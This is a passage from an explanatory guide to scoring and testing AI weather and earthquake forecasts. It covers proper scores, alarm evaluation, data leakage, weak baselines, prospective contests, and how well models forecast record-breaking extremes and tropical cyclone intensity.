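An ensemble can express what both forecasters in the rain example knew. Half its members put 10 mm in one cell and half put it in the other. The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. At every possible amount of rain, it takes the forecast probability of that amount or less, and squares the gap between that probability and what happened (1 if the rain was that amount or less, 0 if it was more). It then adds up the squared gaps over all amounts. For an ensemble, this works out as:

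CRPS = average distance from members to outcome − ½ × average distance between two members

A lower CRPS is better, and its units are those of the forecast. In either cell, half the members have 0 mm and half have 10 mm, so their average distance from the outcome is 5 mm whether 0 or 10 mm falls. Two members picked at random differ by 10 mm half the time, or 5 mm on average. The CRPS is the average distance from the outcome minus half this average difference, so it is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 mm. A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error.

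| Forecast | Mean squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in one named cell | 50 | 5 mm |
| 5 mm in both cells | 25 | 5 mm |
| Ensemble with 10 mm in either cell | 25 (for its average) | 2.5 mm |

Developers can also train models on this score. ECMWF trained AIFS-ENS on a version of CRPS, and Nvidia used it for FourCastNet 3. The network runs several times from the same starting state with different random numbers, and the formula scores the results as a set. If every run gives the 5 mm compromise, the score is 5, so compromising is no longer an advantage. GenCast instead learns to turn random noise into a realistic weather state. These training methods probably explain why Chen and colleagues found realistic energy at each scale in all three models.

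When researchers calculate the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) cell by cell, it can miss errors in how a forecast combines rain across cells. Suppose 10 mm of rain always falls in exactly one of two grid cells, with each equally likely to get it. A correct ensemble puts the rain in the first cell in half its members and in the second cell in the other half. Another ensemble decides on rain in each cell separately, so a quarter of its members have rain in both cells and a quarter have none. Both ensembles have a CRPS of 2.5 mm in each cell. For the total over both cells, however, the correct ensemble has a CRPS of 0, while the other has a CRPS of 1.25 mm. Flood forecasters need river-basin totals, so they should ask for scores on totals too.

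### Alarms for rare events

Officials facing a rare disaster often want a yes-or-no forecast for a particular place and week. The share of correct forecasts is useless for scoring these, because in a region with one large earthquake a century, someone who never raises an alarm is right in 99.9% of months.

It is much more informative to report both the share of earthquakes that the alarms missed and the share of time and area that they covered. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes the usual chart, the Molchan diagram, which plots one against the other. Random alarms fall on the straight line between never raising an alarm (100% missed, 0% covered) and always raising one (0% missed, 100% covered), so random alarms covering 60% of time and area miss about 40% of earthquakes. A useful method falls well below the line. A model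 that produces probabilities gives a whole curve, because people can choose any probability as the threshold for raising an alarm. The right threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed earthquake.

Earthquakes are concentrated in a few fault zones, so measuring alarms by the area they cover can overstate a forecast's skill. Permanent alarms over the 10% of a region that has had half its earthquakes will catch about half of future ones without any knowledge of timing. If each place is weighted by its past rate of earthquakes, these alarms count as covering 50% of the region instead of 10%, and they score about the same as random alarms.

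Beating random alarms is still a weak test of a forecast. In *Testing earthquake predictions*, Luen and Stark (2008) tried a deliberately simple rule: after any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, predict another at least as large within 50 km and 21 days. They applied it to the world's 2,013 such earthquakes from 2000 to 2004. Counting only earthquakes with no larger one nearby in the previous 21 days, the rule predicted 85, with alarms covering at most 0.036% of space and time. They then kept the alarms fixed and shuffled the dates of the earthquakes 1,000 times. The highest number predicted in any shuffle was 48.

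The rule's success is highly significant by the usual standard, but only because shuffling removes the clustering, as it did in the test of the Taiwanese network. Luen and Stark conclude that researchers should compare a prediction method with simple rules like this one using the real, unshuffled earthquakes.

People also have to agree on what counts as a hit. In a long dispute over a Greek method for predicting earthquakes from electrical signals, the participants disagreed even about how many earthquakes the method had predicted.

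### The trial in China

A University of Texas team had the best-known recent success with alarms, finishing first out of 600 entries in a contest in south-western China. UT Austin's *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials* (2023) reports that the team's system correctly predicted 70% of earthquakes a week ahead. Over 30 weeks it had 14 hits, 1 miss and 8 false alarms. Each hit was within about 200 miles of the predicted place and close to the predicted strength.

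*Can We Predict Earthquakes?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the method, which used a network of 150 stations to record sound and electromagnetic signals. Every ten minutes the team calculated 95 statistics from the recordings, then compressed them and gave them to two random forests, one to forecast whether an earthquake would come in the next week and one to forecast its magnitude. The contest ran in real time, so nobody could tune a forecast to an earthquake that had already happened, a safeguard that most published claims of earthquake prediction lack.

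The 70% may be the share of weeks forecast correctly. If each week counted once, the 14 hits, 1 miss and 8 false alarms account for 23 of the 30 weeks, leaving 7 quiet weeks without an alarm. The 14 hits and 7 quiet weeks make 21 correct weeks out of 30, which is 70%. The figure is probably not the share of earthquakes caught, since 14 out of 15 is 93%.

Counted this way, there were alarms in 22 of the 30 weeks, or 73%. Someone who picked 22 weeks at random would catch 11 of the 15 earthquake weeks on average, and 14 or more only about 1.8% of the time. Among 600 people guessing like this, about 11 would do that well, so such a score is less impressive than it would be for a single entry.

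The Texas team also had to get the place and strength right, which is harder to do by luck. The Bureau of Economic Geology's *Bureau Team Wins International Earthquake Forecasting Competition* says the team had come second the year before, which a lucky guesser would be unlikely to do. But some of its success could have come from knowing where earthquakes usually happen. The contest covered Sichuan and Yunnan provinces and targeted earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 and above, which are common there. A circle with a radius of 200 miles covers about 325,000 square kilometres, more than a third of the provinces' combined area. If it were centred on the busiest faults, it would include an even larger share of the earthquakes there.

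The hits and misses can't be placed on a Molchan diagram without some more information:

- the distance and magnitude error that counted as a hit, fixed before the trial began
- every weekly forecast, including those for quiet weeks
- the share of past earthquakes that fell inside each alarm circle
- the results of a simple rule on the same weeks, such as always predicting a typical earthquake on the most active fault

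The team could also test whether the sensors helped by training the same random forests on the earthquake catalogue alone and comparing the results. The US Geological Survey told Communications of the ACM that "it is too soon to say whether this is a breakthrough" and that other researchers need to test the method in other regions.

### Leakage

A test can also fail because the model had information that a real forecaster would not have had, which machine-learning researchers call leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews of errors from 17 scientific fields and found leakage in every field, affecting 294 papers in total. By May 2024, the count on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts don't measure how common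 leakage is, because the researchers gathered reviews that had found errors. They are probably undercounts, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined forecasts of civil war, where papers in leading journals had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

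Three forms are particularly likely with geophysical data.

**Neighbouring days or places.** Suppose each day's departure from average is 0.8 times the previous day's plus a random change. A genuine forecast ten days ahead can then explain only about 1% of the variation. If a researcher trains a network on a random 80% of days and tests it on the rest, about 64% of the test days will have both the day before and the day after in the training set. Neighbouring days have similar weather maps, so a flexible network can match a test day to its neighbours and average what followed them. That would explain 78% of the variation on those test days without the network having learned anything about forecasting.

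Information can also leak between training and test data that are close together in space. Neighbouring pixels of a satellite image are nearly identical, and one review on Princeton University's list found dependence between training and test data in all 17 satellite-imaging papers it covered. Aftershocks of one earthquake can also end up in both the training and test data. The remedy is to divide the data into large blocks, such as whole years or regions, and leave a gap between them. For a ten-day forecast, the gap must be at least ten days, because a training example that starts on 30 December has the weather on 9 January as its target.

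Testing a model on records that were revised later can give it information that forecasters didn't have. Seismologists correct magnitudes and add missed aftershocks for months or years after an earthquake, so a model tested on the final catalogue has better data on the first hours than any forecaster had. Some researchers also remove aftershocks and foreshocks before testing, but as Luen and Stark point out, nobody can tell that an earthquake is a foreshock until the larger one happens. The US National Hurricane Center revises storm tracks after the season, so a test that starts from the revised positions gives the model a better start than forecasters had. Smoothing causes the same problem because a seven-day average centred on today includes the next three days.

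The ERA5 reanalysis takes in observations in 12-hour windows, so its estimate of the atmosphere at noon includes measurements made up to 21:00. ECMWF's live forecast started at noon uses measurements only until 15:00, so a model started from ERA5 at noon gets six extra hours of observations. Lam and colleagues avoided this in their main tests of GraphCast by starting forecasts at 6:00 and 18:00, when ERA5 includes observations from only three hours ahead, like the live system. Even then, no forecaster could have used ERA5 at the time, because ECMWF publishes it days later.

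Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leaks and publish the answers with the model. The questions cover mistakes that are easy to make without noticing, such as using the whole data set, including the test years, to choose the input variables. Contests avoid most of these mistakes because an outsider holds the test data.

### Weak baselines

In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim (not the Hakim who adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions) found a related problem in papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and reported beating a standard numerical method. Of 76 such papers, 60, or 79%, had compared the network with a weak baseline. They also found signs that researchers tend to leave out unfavourable results, which would make the methods look better in print than they are.

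Most of these papers are about speed, which is easy to exaggerate. In three dimensions, making the grid boxes eight times wider and the time steps eight times longer cuts the computation by a factor of 8⁴, or about 4,000. If a network is 1,000 times faster than a solver on the fine grid but only as accurate as that solver on the coarse grid, the solver on the coarse grid is still about four times faster than the network. McGreivy and Hakim ask for comparisons with an efficient method for the same problem, at equal accuracy or equal running time.

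Earthquake researchers make a similar mistake when they fit ETAS carelessly. Mousavi and colleagues say papers often run it with generic parameter values that may not suit the region.

### Testing on the future

The surest protection against leakage is a prospective test, in which researchers fix the forecast before the events happen. In a pseudo-prospective test, they run the model on past data but give it only what was available at each date. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) treats pseudo-prospective tests as preparation for prospective ones, or as a supplement to them. A pseudo-prospective test can be done in weeks and cover decades, but the researchers already know which earthquakes happened, and that can influence their choices.

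Seismologists built the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) to run prospective tests. Modellers submit their forecasts, or code that produces them, and CSEP scores them all on the same earthquakes with the same tests. The Californian next-day forecasts that Bayona and colleagues evaluated came from this project. CSEP grew out of a change in the questions seismologists were asking. Zhuang and Sornette describe a 1999 debate in *Nature* that began with whether anyone could reliably predict individual earthquakes and moved on to how predictable earthquakes are and how to measure that predictability.

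Mousavi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most AI-based earthquake forecasts had never been put through the standard tests, although free software makes those tests easy to run. They added that seismologists still hadn't agreed on which tests a model must pass.

The other obstacle is the time a test takes. If the information gain is small and earthquakes are independent, a model needs roughly 8 ÷ gain earthquakes before its lead is twice the size of the statistical error, or about 80 for a gain of 0.1 per earthquake. The Californian test had 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more in eleven years, so 80 would take about a year and a half, and somewhat longer because earthquakes cluster. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, the same region should have an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more about every six and a half years, so showing the same gain on those alone would take around 500 years. A prospective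 test can show which model is better at ordinary earthquakes within a few years, but for large ones researchers will have to pool data from the whole world or accept indirect evidence.

### Forecasts three and four weeks ahead

Weather forecasts can be checked much sooner than earthquake forecasts. In August 2025 ECMWF started the AI Weather Quest, a public contest for forecasts beyond the two-week limit. Every week, teams submit global forecasts of temperature, air pressure and rainfall for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. Beucler and colleagues note that models built for ordinary weather forecasting often do worse than climatology after about ten days.

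The teams forecast the probability that a value will fall in each of five ranges. For each place, ECMWF divides past values for that time of year into five equally likely ranges, such as the coldest fifth through the warmest fifth for temperature. Climatology gives each range a 20% probability. The score is a version of CRPS for ranges. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast probability of "this range or lower" and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it did not), then compares the total with climatology's.

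Even very good forecasts get small scores at this range. Suppose the true chances, from coldest fifth to warmest, are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30%, so the warmest fifth is three times as likely as the coldest. A forecaster who gives exactly these probabilities has an expected skill of only 0.08. A forecaster who detects the same pattern but exaggerates it, giving 0, 5, 15, 30 and 50%, has an expected skill of −0.11. Overconfidence can therefore make an informative forecast score worse than climatology, which helps to explain why so many entries finish below zero.

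*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first period, September to November 2025, five models beat climatology, a forecast of 20% for every range every week, at both lead times. In the second period, December to February, seven did. ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026) lists 18 teams as eligible for ranking that winter, so the other 11 would have scored better by submitting climatology at one or both lead times.

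Talib and colleagues suggested that the teams were improving their models. ECMWF checked this after a member of the contest's advisory board asked. Its *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) reports that the number of models with positive skill rose over the first year, but mostly because new models joined. Among models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks, the number with positive skill stayed fairly steady. Scores were also particularly good during the current El Niño–related event and recent heatwaves, so a model's average depends partly on which months it entered.

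The winner in both periods was MicroDuet, from a team led by Microsoft. It uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, and it significantly beat the uncorrected forecasts for all three variables at both lead times. The best purely data-driven model, from ECMWF itself, made few significant improvements on the physics-based forecasts except for rainfall. Rainfall was an easier target because the physics-based models of all six weather agencies in the comparison did worse than climatology on it in autumn 2025, even after correction for their usual biases, according to *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026). The team that came second for week three in winter said its rainfall method took fewer than 100 lines of extra code.

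Climatology is a modest baseline for a contest with dozens of entries, and ECMWF plans to add a harder one, the average of the data-driven models. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF also announced its first machine-learning model for this range in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). The model's forecasts run up to six weeks ahead and are still experimental.

### A checklist for scores and tests

1. Work out which forecast would get the best score. If the answer is a blurred average, ask how much small-scale energy the model keeps, and compare it with an ensemble average.
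2. For probabilities, look for a proper score such as log-likelihood or CRPS, calculated for regional totals as well as single cells.
3. For alarms, get the hits, misses and false alarms, the share of time and area covered (weighted by past activity), and the results of a simple rule on the same events.
4. Check that the training data end before the test begins, with a gap at least as long as the forecast.
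5. Check that every input existed in that form when the forecast would have gone out.
6. Find out who tuned the baseline and how carefully. Compare speeds only at equal accuracy.
7. Give most weight to forecasts that someone else stored before the events. Count the events, and count how many other models entered.

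## Testing on record-breaking events

A model can have the best average score and still fail on the days that matter most, because those days hardly affect the average. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted 162,751 heat records in 2020, about one in every 1,100 of the land temperatures they checked. Suppose one model has a root-mean-square error of 2.0 degrees on ordinary days and 3 degrees on record days, while another has errors of 1.9 and 5. At that rate of records, their errors over all days are 2.0 and 1.9, so the second model scores 5% better overall even though its error on record days is 2 degrees larger.

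AI weather models can have lower errors than physics-based models overall and still forecast some extreme or unusual storms poorly. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS, the centre's AI model, has errors 5 to 15% lower than its physics-based model on most variables but tends to forecast tropical cyclones that are too weak. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on typhoon tracks overall between 2020 and 2024 but did worse on typhoons that turned suddenly, such as Khanun in 2023.

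A method that forecasts from past cases is most reliable within the range of those cases. Suppose someone has timed stones falling from heights of up to 10 metres, with the longest fall taking 1.43 seconds, and forecasts each new fall from the most similar one on record. For a drop of 20 metres she will forecast 1.43 seconds, but the stone will take 2.02. The equation for a falling body gives the right time for both heights. Physics-based weather models share this advantage only partly, because their approximate formulas for clouds and gusts also depend on past observations. A neural network does more than copy the nearest case, so it might learn the equation from the short drops.

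### Training without the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed the strongest storms from a model's training data to test whether it could forecast storms stronger than those it was trained on. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example.

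They used FourCastNet, which needs little enough computing to be trained many times. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, so they deleted every state from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all storms of Category 3 and above. As a control, they trained another version after deleting a quarter of the data at random while keeping all the strong storms. They then tested the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which in the reanalysis means a pressure below 970 hPa.

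| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Strengthened fairly realistically, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed | About the same |
| Category 3–5 storms removed everywhere | Strengthening stalled near 980 hPa |
| Category 3–5 storms removed from one ocean basin | Strengthened in that basin too, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Its winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day. Nearly all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms had Lee reaching Category 5, but about a day late. Every forecast from the model trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and none took its central pressure below 980 hPa within five days. Given a storm that was already very strong, this model forecast that it would weaken towards the strengths in the training data.

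Ordinary scores would not have revealed the failure, because the model trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, storm tracks, and Category 1 and 2 storms.

Its training data still contained many deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, but these didn't help. They draw their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that condensing water releases. Strong tropical storms in another ocean did help, and the version trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the full model on 3 of the 13 Category 5 storms in the western Pacific.

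In a real cyclone, the pressure force pulling air inwards roughly balances the forces pushing it outwards. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecast storms broke this balance whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. The full model therefore probably did better because it had examples of strong cyclones to learn from, not because it followed this balance more closely.

The test is harsh because the model must forecast Category 5 storms after training on none stronger than Category 2. Today's models have Category 5 storms in their training data, and the next unprecedented storm may be only slightly stronger than those. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to have the same weakness because those models learn in the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet.

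### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. It dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide, while the most in the AI models' training data for that area was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a day of such rain occurs about once in 150 years. The AI models GraphCast and AIFS both forecast a peak above 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. FuXi, another AI model, forecast about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well, so this case isn't evidence that AI models forecast such events better than physics-based ones.

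The rain was unprecedented for Dubai, but the training data included many storms of the same type elsewhere in the northern hemisphere with as much rain or more. The researchers distinguish extrapolation, in which a model learns from weaker storms in the same place, from translocation, in which it learns from equally strong storms elsewhere.

To test whether GraphCast's forecast for Dubai drew on storms elsewhere, researchers trained the model further on altered data. They left Dubai's own history unchanged but capped the rain in similar storms everywhere else at 30 mm per 12 hours. The altered model still forecast the winds and pressure correctly, and its global scores hardly changed, but its peak rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm. This indicates that GraphCast had learned from storms elsewhere.

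This is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because cutting the rain taught the model a false rule, that conditions like Dubai's bring only 30 mm. Deleting those storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would have left the model without examples but wouldn't have taught it anything false.

GraphCast also underestimated storms within the range of its training data, which included one of 126 mm. The five heaviest comparable events from 2020 to 2023 brought 90 mm or more, but its five-day forecasts for them peaked at 30 to 60 mm. Blurring explains part of the underestimate. FuXi blurs more than GraphCast, and FuXi's Dubai forecast improved greatly when the storm was only a day away.

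### Heat, cold and wind records

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's main single physics-based forecast, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. They defined a record as a value more extreme than any in the reanalysis from 1979 to 2017 for the same grid square and calendar month. In 2020, that gave them 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in addition to the heat records.

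Over all days, most of the AI models beat HRES on temperature, and all of them beat it on wind. On record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. The gap was widest in the first few days and narrowed after about five days. It also appeared in 2018 and with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's live analysis.

The gap depended on how far the weather broke the record. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with that margin, as if their forecasts were capped near the old record, while HRES's error on cold records stayed about the same. The AI models also predicted too few records, while HRES predicted roughly the right number.

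Much of this could come from how the researchers chose the cases. Suppose the best possible forecast for tomorrow is 35 degrees, give or take 2. If the temperature reaches 39, a model that forecasts the average will be 4 degrees too low, even though no better forecast was possible. A test that scores only the days that turned out extreme will find this shortfall every time, and the shortfall will grow with the margin by which the day broke the record.

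Scoring forecasts only on record-breaking days also rewards forecasters who always warn. If 10 out of 1,000 days set heat records, a forecaster who predicts a record every day catches all 10 but raises 990 false alarms. Another who predicts a record on 12 days and is right on 7 of them raises only 5 false alarms, but scores worse on the record days.

| | Records caught | False alarms | Brier score over all days |
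|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 10 of 10 | 990 | 0.990 |
| Warns on 12 days | 7 of 10 | 5 | 0.008 |
| Never warns | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.010 |

A forecaster who always warns of a record looks perfect when judged only on the 10 record days, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms and ran a separate test on cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record. HRES still did better than GraphCast.

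Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison was still unfair. The three AI models were trained to minimize squared error, so they forecast averages, while HRES produces one possible version of the weather, which can reach an extreme. They instead compared ensembles on heat over land in 2022, using GenCast and WeatherNext 2, a newer Google DeepMind model, as the AI models. They fixed the record for each place, month and hour in advance and scored every day, whether or not a record was broken.

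| Forecasts of heat records | Improvement in Brier score, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| The same, with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The correction shifts and widens the physics-based ensemble to account for its past errors. The corrected ensemble misses about as few records as the AI models, but it predicts too many, so its Brier score is worse.

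Which dataset is treated as the true temperature matters more for records than for ordinary days. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 record-breaking cases in the reanalysis and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI models clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against the operational analysis, which had supplied some of their training data. When scored against the reanalysis, the ensemble was sometimes better. The researchers therefore checked the forecasts against readings from 5,778 weather stations, which the models hadn't trained on directly. WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the ensemble at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, and GenCast was 7% and 16% better.

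This is a strong reply on heat, and it contradicts Zhang and colleagues' expectation that AI ensembles would probably struggle with records too. But it covers one year and one variable, and results for cold and wind records could differ. Averaging also doesn't easily explain why Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap at short range, when the possible outcomes are most alike. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a problem with extrapolation.

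The model versions in the heat study may have trained on weather from 2022, which would leak test data into training, so this is worth checking. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) chose test years to suit each model's training period, and they tested the operational versions of the same two models only on storms from 2025.

### Why AI models make storms too weak

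AI models are much better at placing a tropical cyclone than at forecasting its strength. Chalumeau and colleagues scored forecasts of 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of those storms, WeatherNext 2 (which they call FGN) gave more probability to the true position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. But the strongest winds it forecast were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble's were closer to the operational analysis.

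A model can score well around a storm and still underestimate its peak winds. On storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast had a better CRPS around cyclones than FourCastNet 3 but underestimated the peak winds by more. The score averages over the whole region around a storm, most of which is far from the strongest winds.

Lowry reports that AIFS's hurricane intensity forecasts in 2025 were worse than a simple climatology. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) found that its maximum wind forecasts were off by an average of 28.9 knots over 70 storms worldwide. The average bias was −28.8 knots, so nearly every forecast was too weak.

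AIFS's grid boxes are about 28 km wide, too coarse for the small core where a cyclone's strongest winds blow. ECMWF also trains the model on forecasts of up to 72 hours as well as on single steps, which blurs its output and makes the problem worse. Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, trained a version without the longer forecasts. On storms from 2022 to 2024, it predicted central pressure about as well as ECMWF's physics-based model, and better beyond 36 hours. Four days before Cyclone Mocha reached 944 hPa in 2023, this version forecast 946 hPa, the physics-based model 959 and the version trained on longer forecasts 971.

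The change made forecasts of general weather less accurate, although the new version still beat the physics-based model. Both versions trained on the same storms, so much of AIFS's weakness comes from how ECMWF trained it rather than from a shortage of strong storms in the data.

### The correction of August 2026

ECMWF and the University of Cambridge chose to leave AIFS as it was and correct its output. AIFS-TC works in four steps:

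1. AIFS makes its usual forecast, and a tracking program finds the storm in it and reads off its position and strength.
2. One set of models, made of decision trees, estimates AIFS's error from 112 numbers that describe the storm and its surroundings.
3. A set of neural networks estimates the same error from maps of wind, temperature, pressure-surface height and humidity around the storm, plus 33 of those numbers.
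4. The system adds 60% of the first estimate and 40% of the second to the AIFS forecast.

For example, AIFS might forecast 45 knots, which the trees estimate is 50 knots too low and the networks estimate is 40 knots too low. The correction is then 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46 knots, and the final forecast is 91 knots.

The models were trained on AIFS's errors on storms from 2016 to 2024, with rapid intensification given double weight. The team kept 2025 out of training to use as the test. Claude Fable 5, an AI model, designed and built the system in a few hours under one scientist's direction.

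| Average error in maximum wind, 2025 (knots) | AIFS | AIFS-TC | DeepMind | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All oceans | 28.9 | 10.8 | 10.2 | – |
| North Atlantic and eastern Pacific | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Rapid intensification | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |

The correction cut the error by almost a factor of three. The differences between AIFS-TC, DeepMind's model and the official forecasts are small enough that they could be due to chance. The official forecasters were at a slight disadvantage because they had to publish before the other two forecasts were ready.

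A correction can do this only because AIFS's forecast contains useful information about strength even when its wind speed is wrong. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) reports that even simple linear corrections to AI forecasts extract information about future strength that the starting conditions don't provide. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* gives similar evidence, reporting that DeepMind's cyclone model beats HAFS, a specialised high-resolution hurricane model, on intensity while using coarser input than most global models.

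AIFS-TC bases its correction only on the AIFS forecast and the latest estimate of the storm, so it can't account for information missing from both. Two storms may look alike in the AIFS forecast and then develop differently because one passes over deeper warm water, but AIFS-TC would correct both by about the same amount. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that satellite images and data on the heat stored in the ocean might help. AIFS-TC and the systems it was compared with all underestimated Hurricane Melissa's peak intensity.

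The correction would probably still be too small for a storm far stronger than any between 2016 and 2024. Decision trees build their estimates from errors in the training data, so they are unlikely to correct by much more than AIFS's largest errors in those years. The test provides little evidence on this, because the Category 5 cases in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific came from only two storms.

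The results on rapid intensification should also be read with care, because the table includes only cases where it happened. In those cases, AIFS-TC's forecasts were too low by 19.5 knots on average and the official forecasts by 19.7. Even an ideal forecaster would be too low on storms selected for strengthening unusually fast. Counting these cases double in training pushes a model towards stronger forecasts, which improves its results in this row but could cause false alarms for other storms. A fuller test would also score the storms that might have intensified rapidly but didn't.

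When ECMWF announced the correction, it was still a prototype that the centre had not yet run in real time. Lowry advised readers to stay wary for the rest of the 2026 season when ECMWF's AI ensemble forecast a weak hurricane.

### Running a test on extremes

1. Define the extreme before looking at the test years, for example as anything beyond the training data for that place and month. Then look for similar events of equal strength elsewhere in the training data. If there are some, a good forecast shows that the model can learn from other regions, but not that it can extrapolate.

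2. If retraining is affordable, delete the strongest events and test on them. Train a control from which you have deleted as much data at random, so that you can tell the effect of losing the extremes from the effect of having less data. The same test would suit earthquake networks. Someone could remove every sequence with an earthquake above magnitude 6.5, retrain the network, refit ETAS to the same reduced catalogue, and score both on the missing sequences.

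3. Score the extremes separately from the average, but include every day or storm on which one could have happened. The Brier score for "a record will fall" does this.

4. Compare like with like. Set an AI ensemble against a physics-based ensemble, and correct both for their usual errors. A corrected AI model will often beat an uncorrected physics-based one just because of the correction.

5. Plot the error against how far each event went beyond the old record. If the error grows steadily with the margin, compare it with the growth for a physics-based ensemble's average, which should fall short on such days too. Faster growth in the AI model suggests that it can't extrapolate.

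6. Check the result against direct measurements such as weather stations, and count separate events. One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring grid squares, so 162,751 records may come from a much smaller number of heatwaves.

Researchers can simulate extreme events when there are too few real ones to test on. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model produced a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Such storms could serve as test cases or extra training data, but they are only as realistic as the model that made them. In 2025, Sun and colleagues considered physics-based models a more promising source than generative AI, which nobody had yet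 shown to produce realistic extremes beyond its training data.
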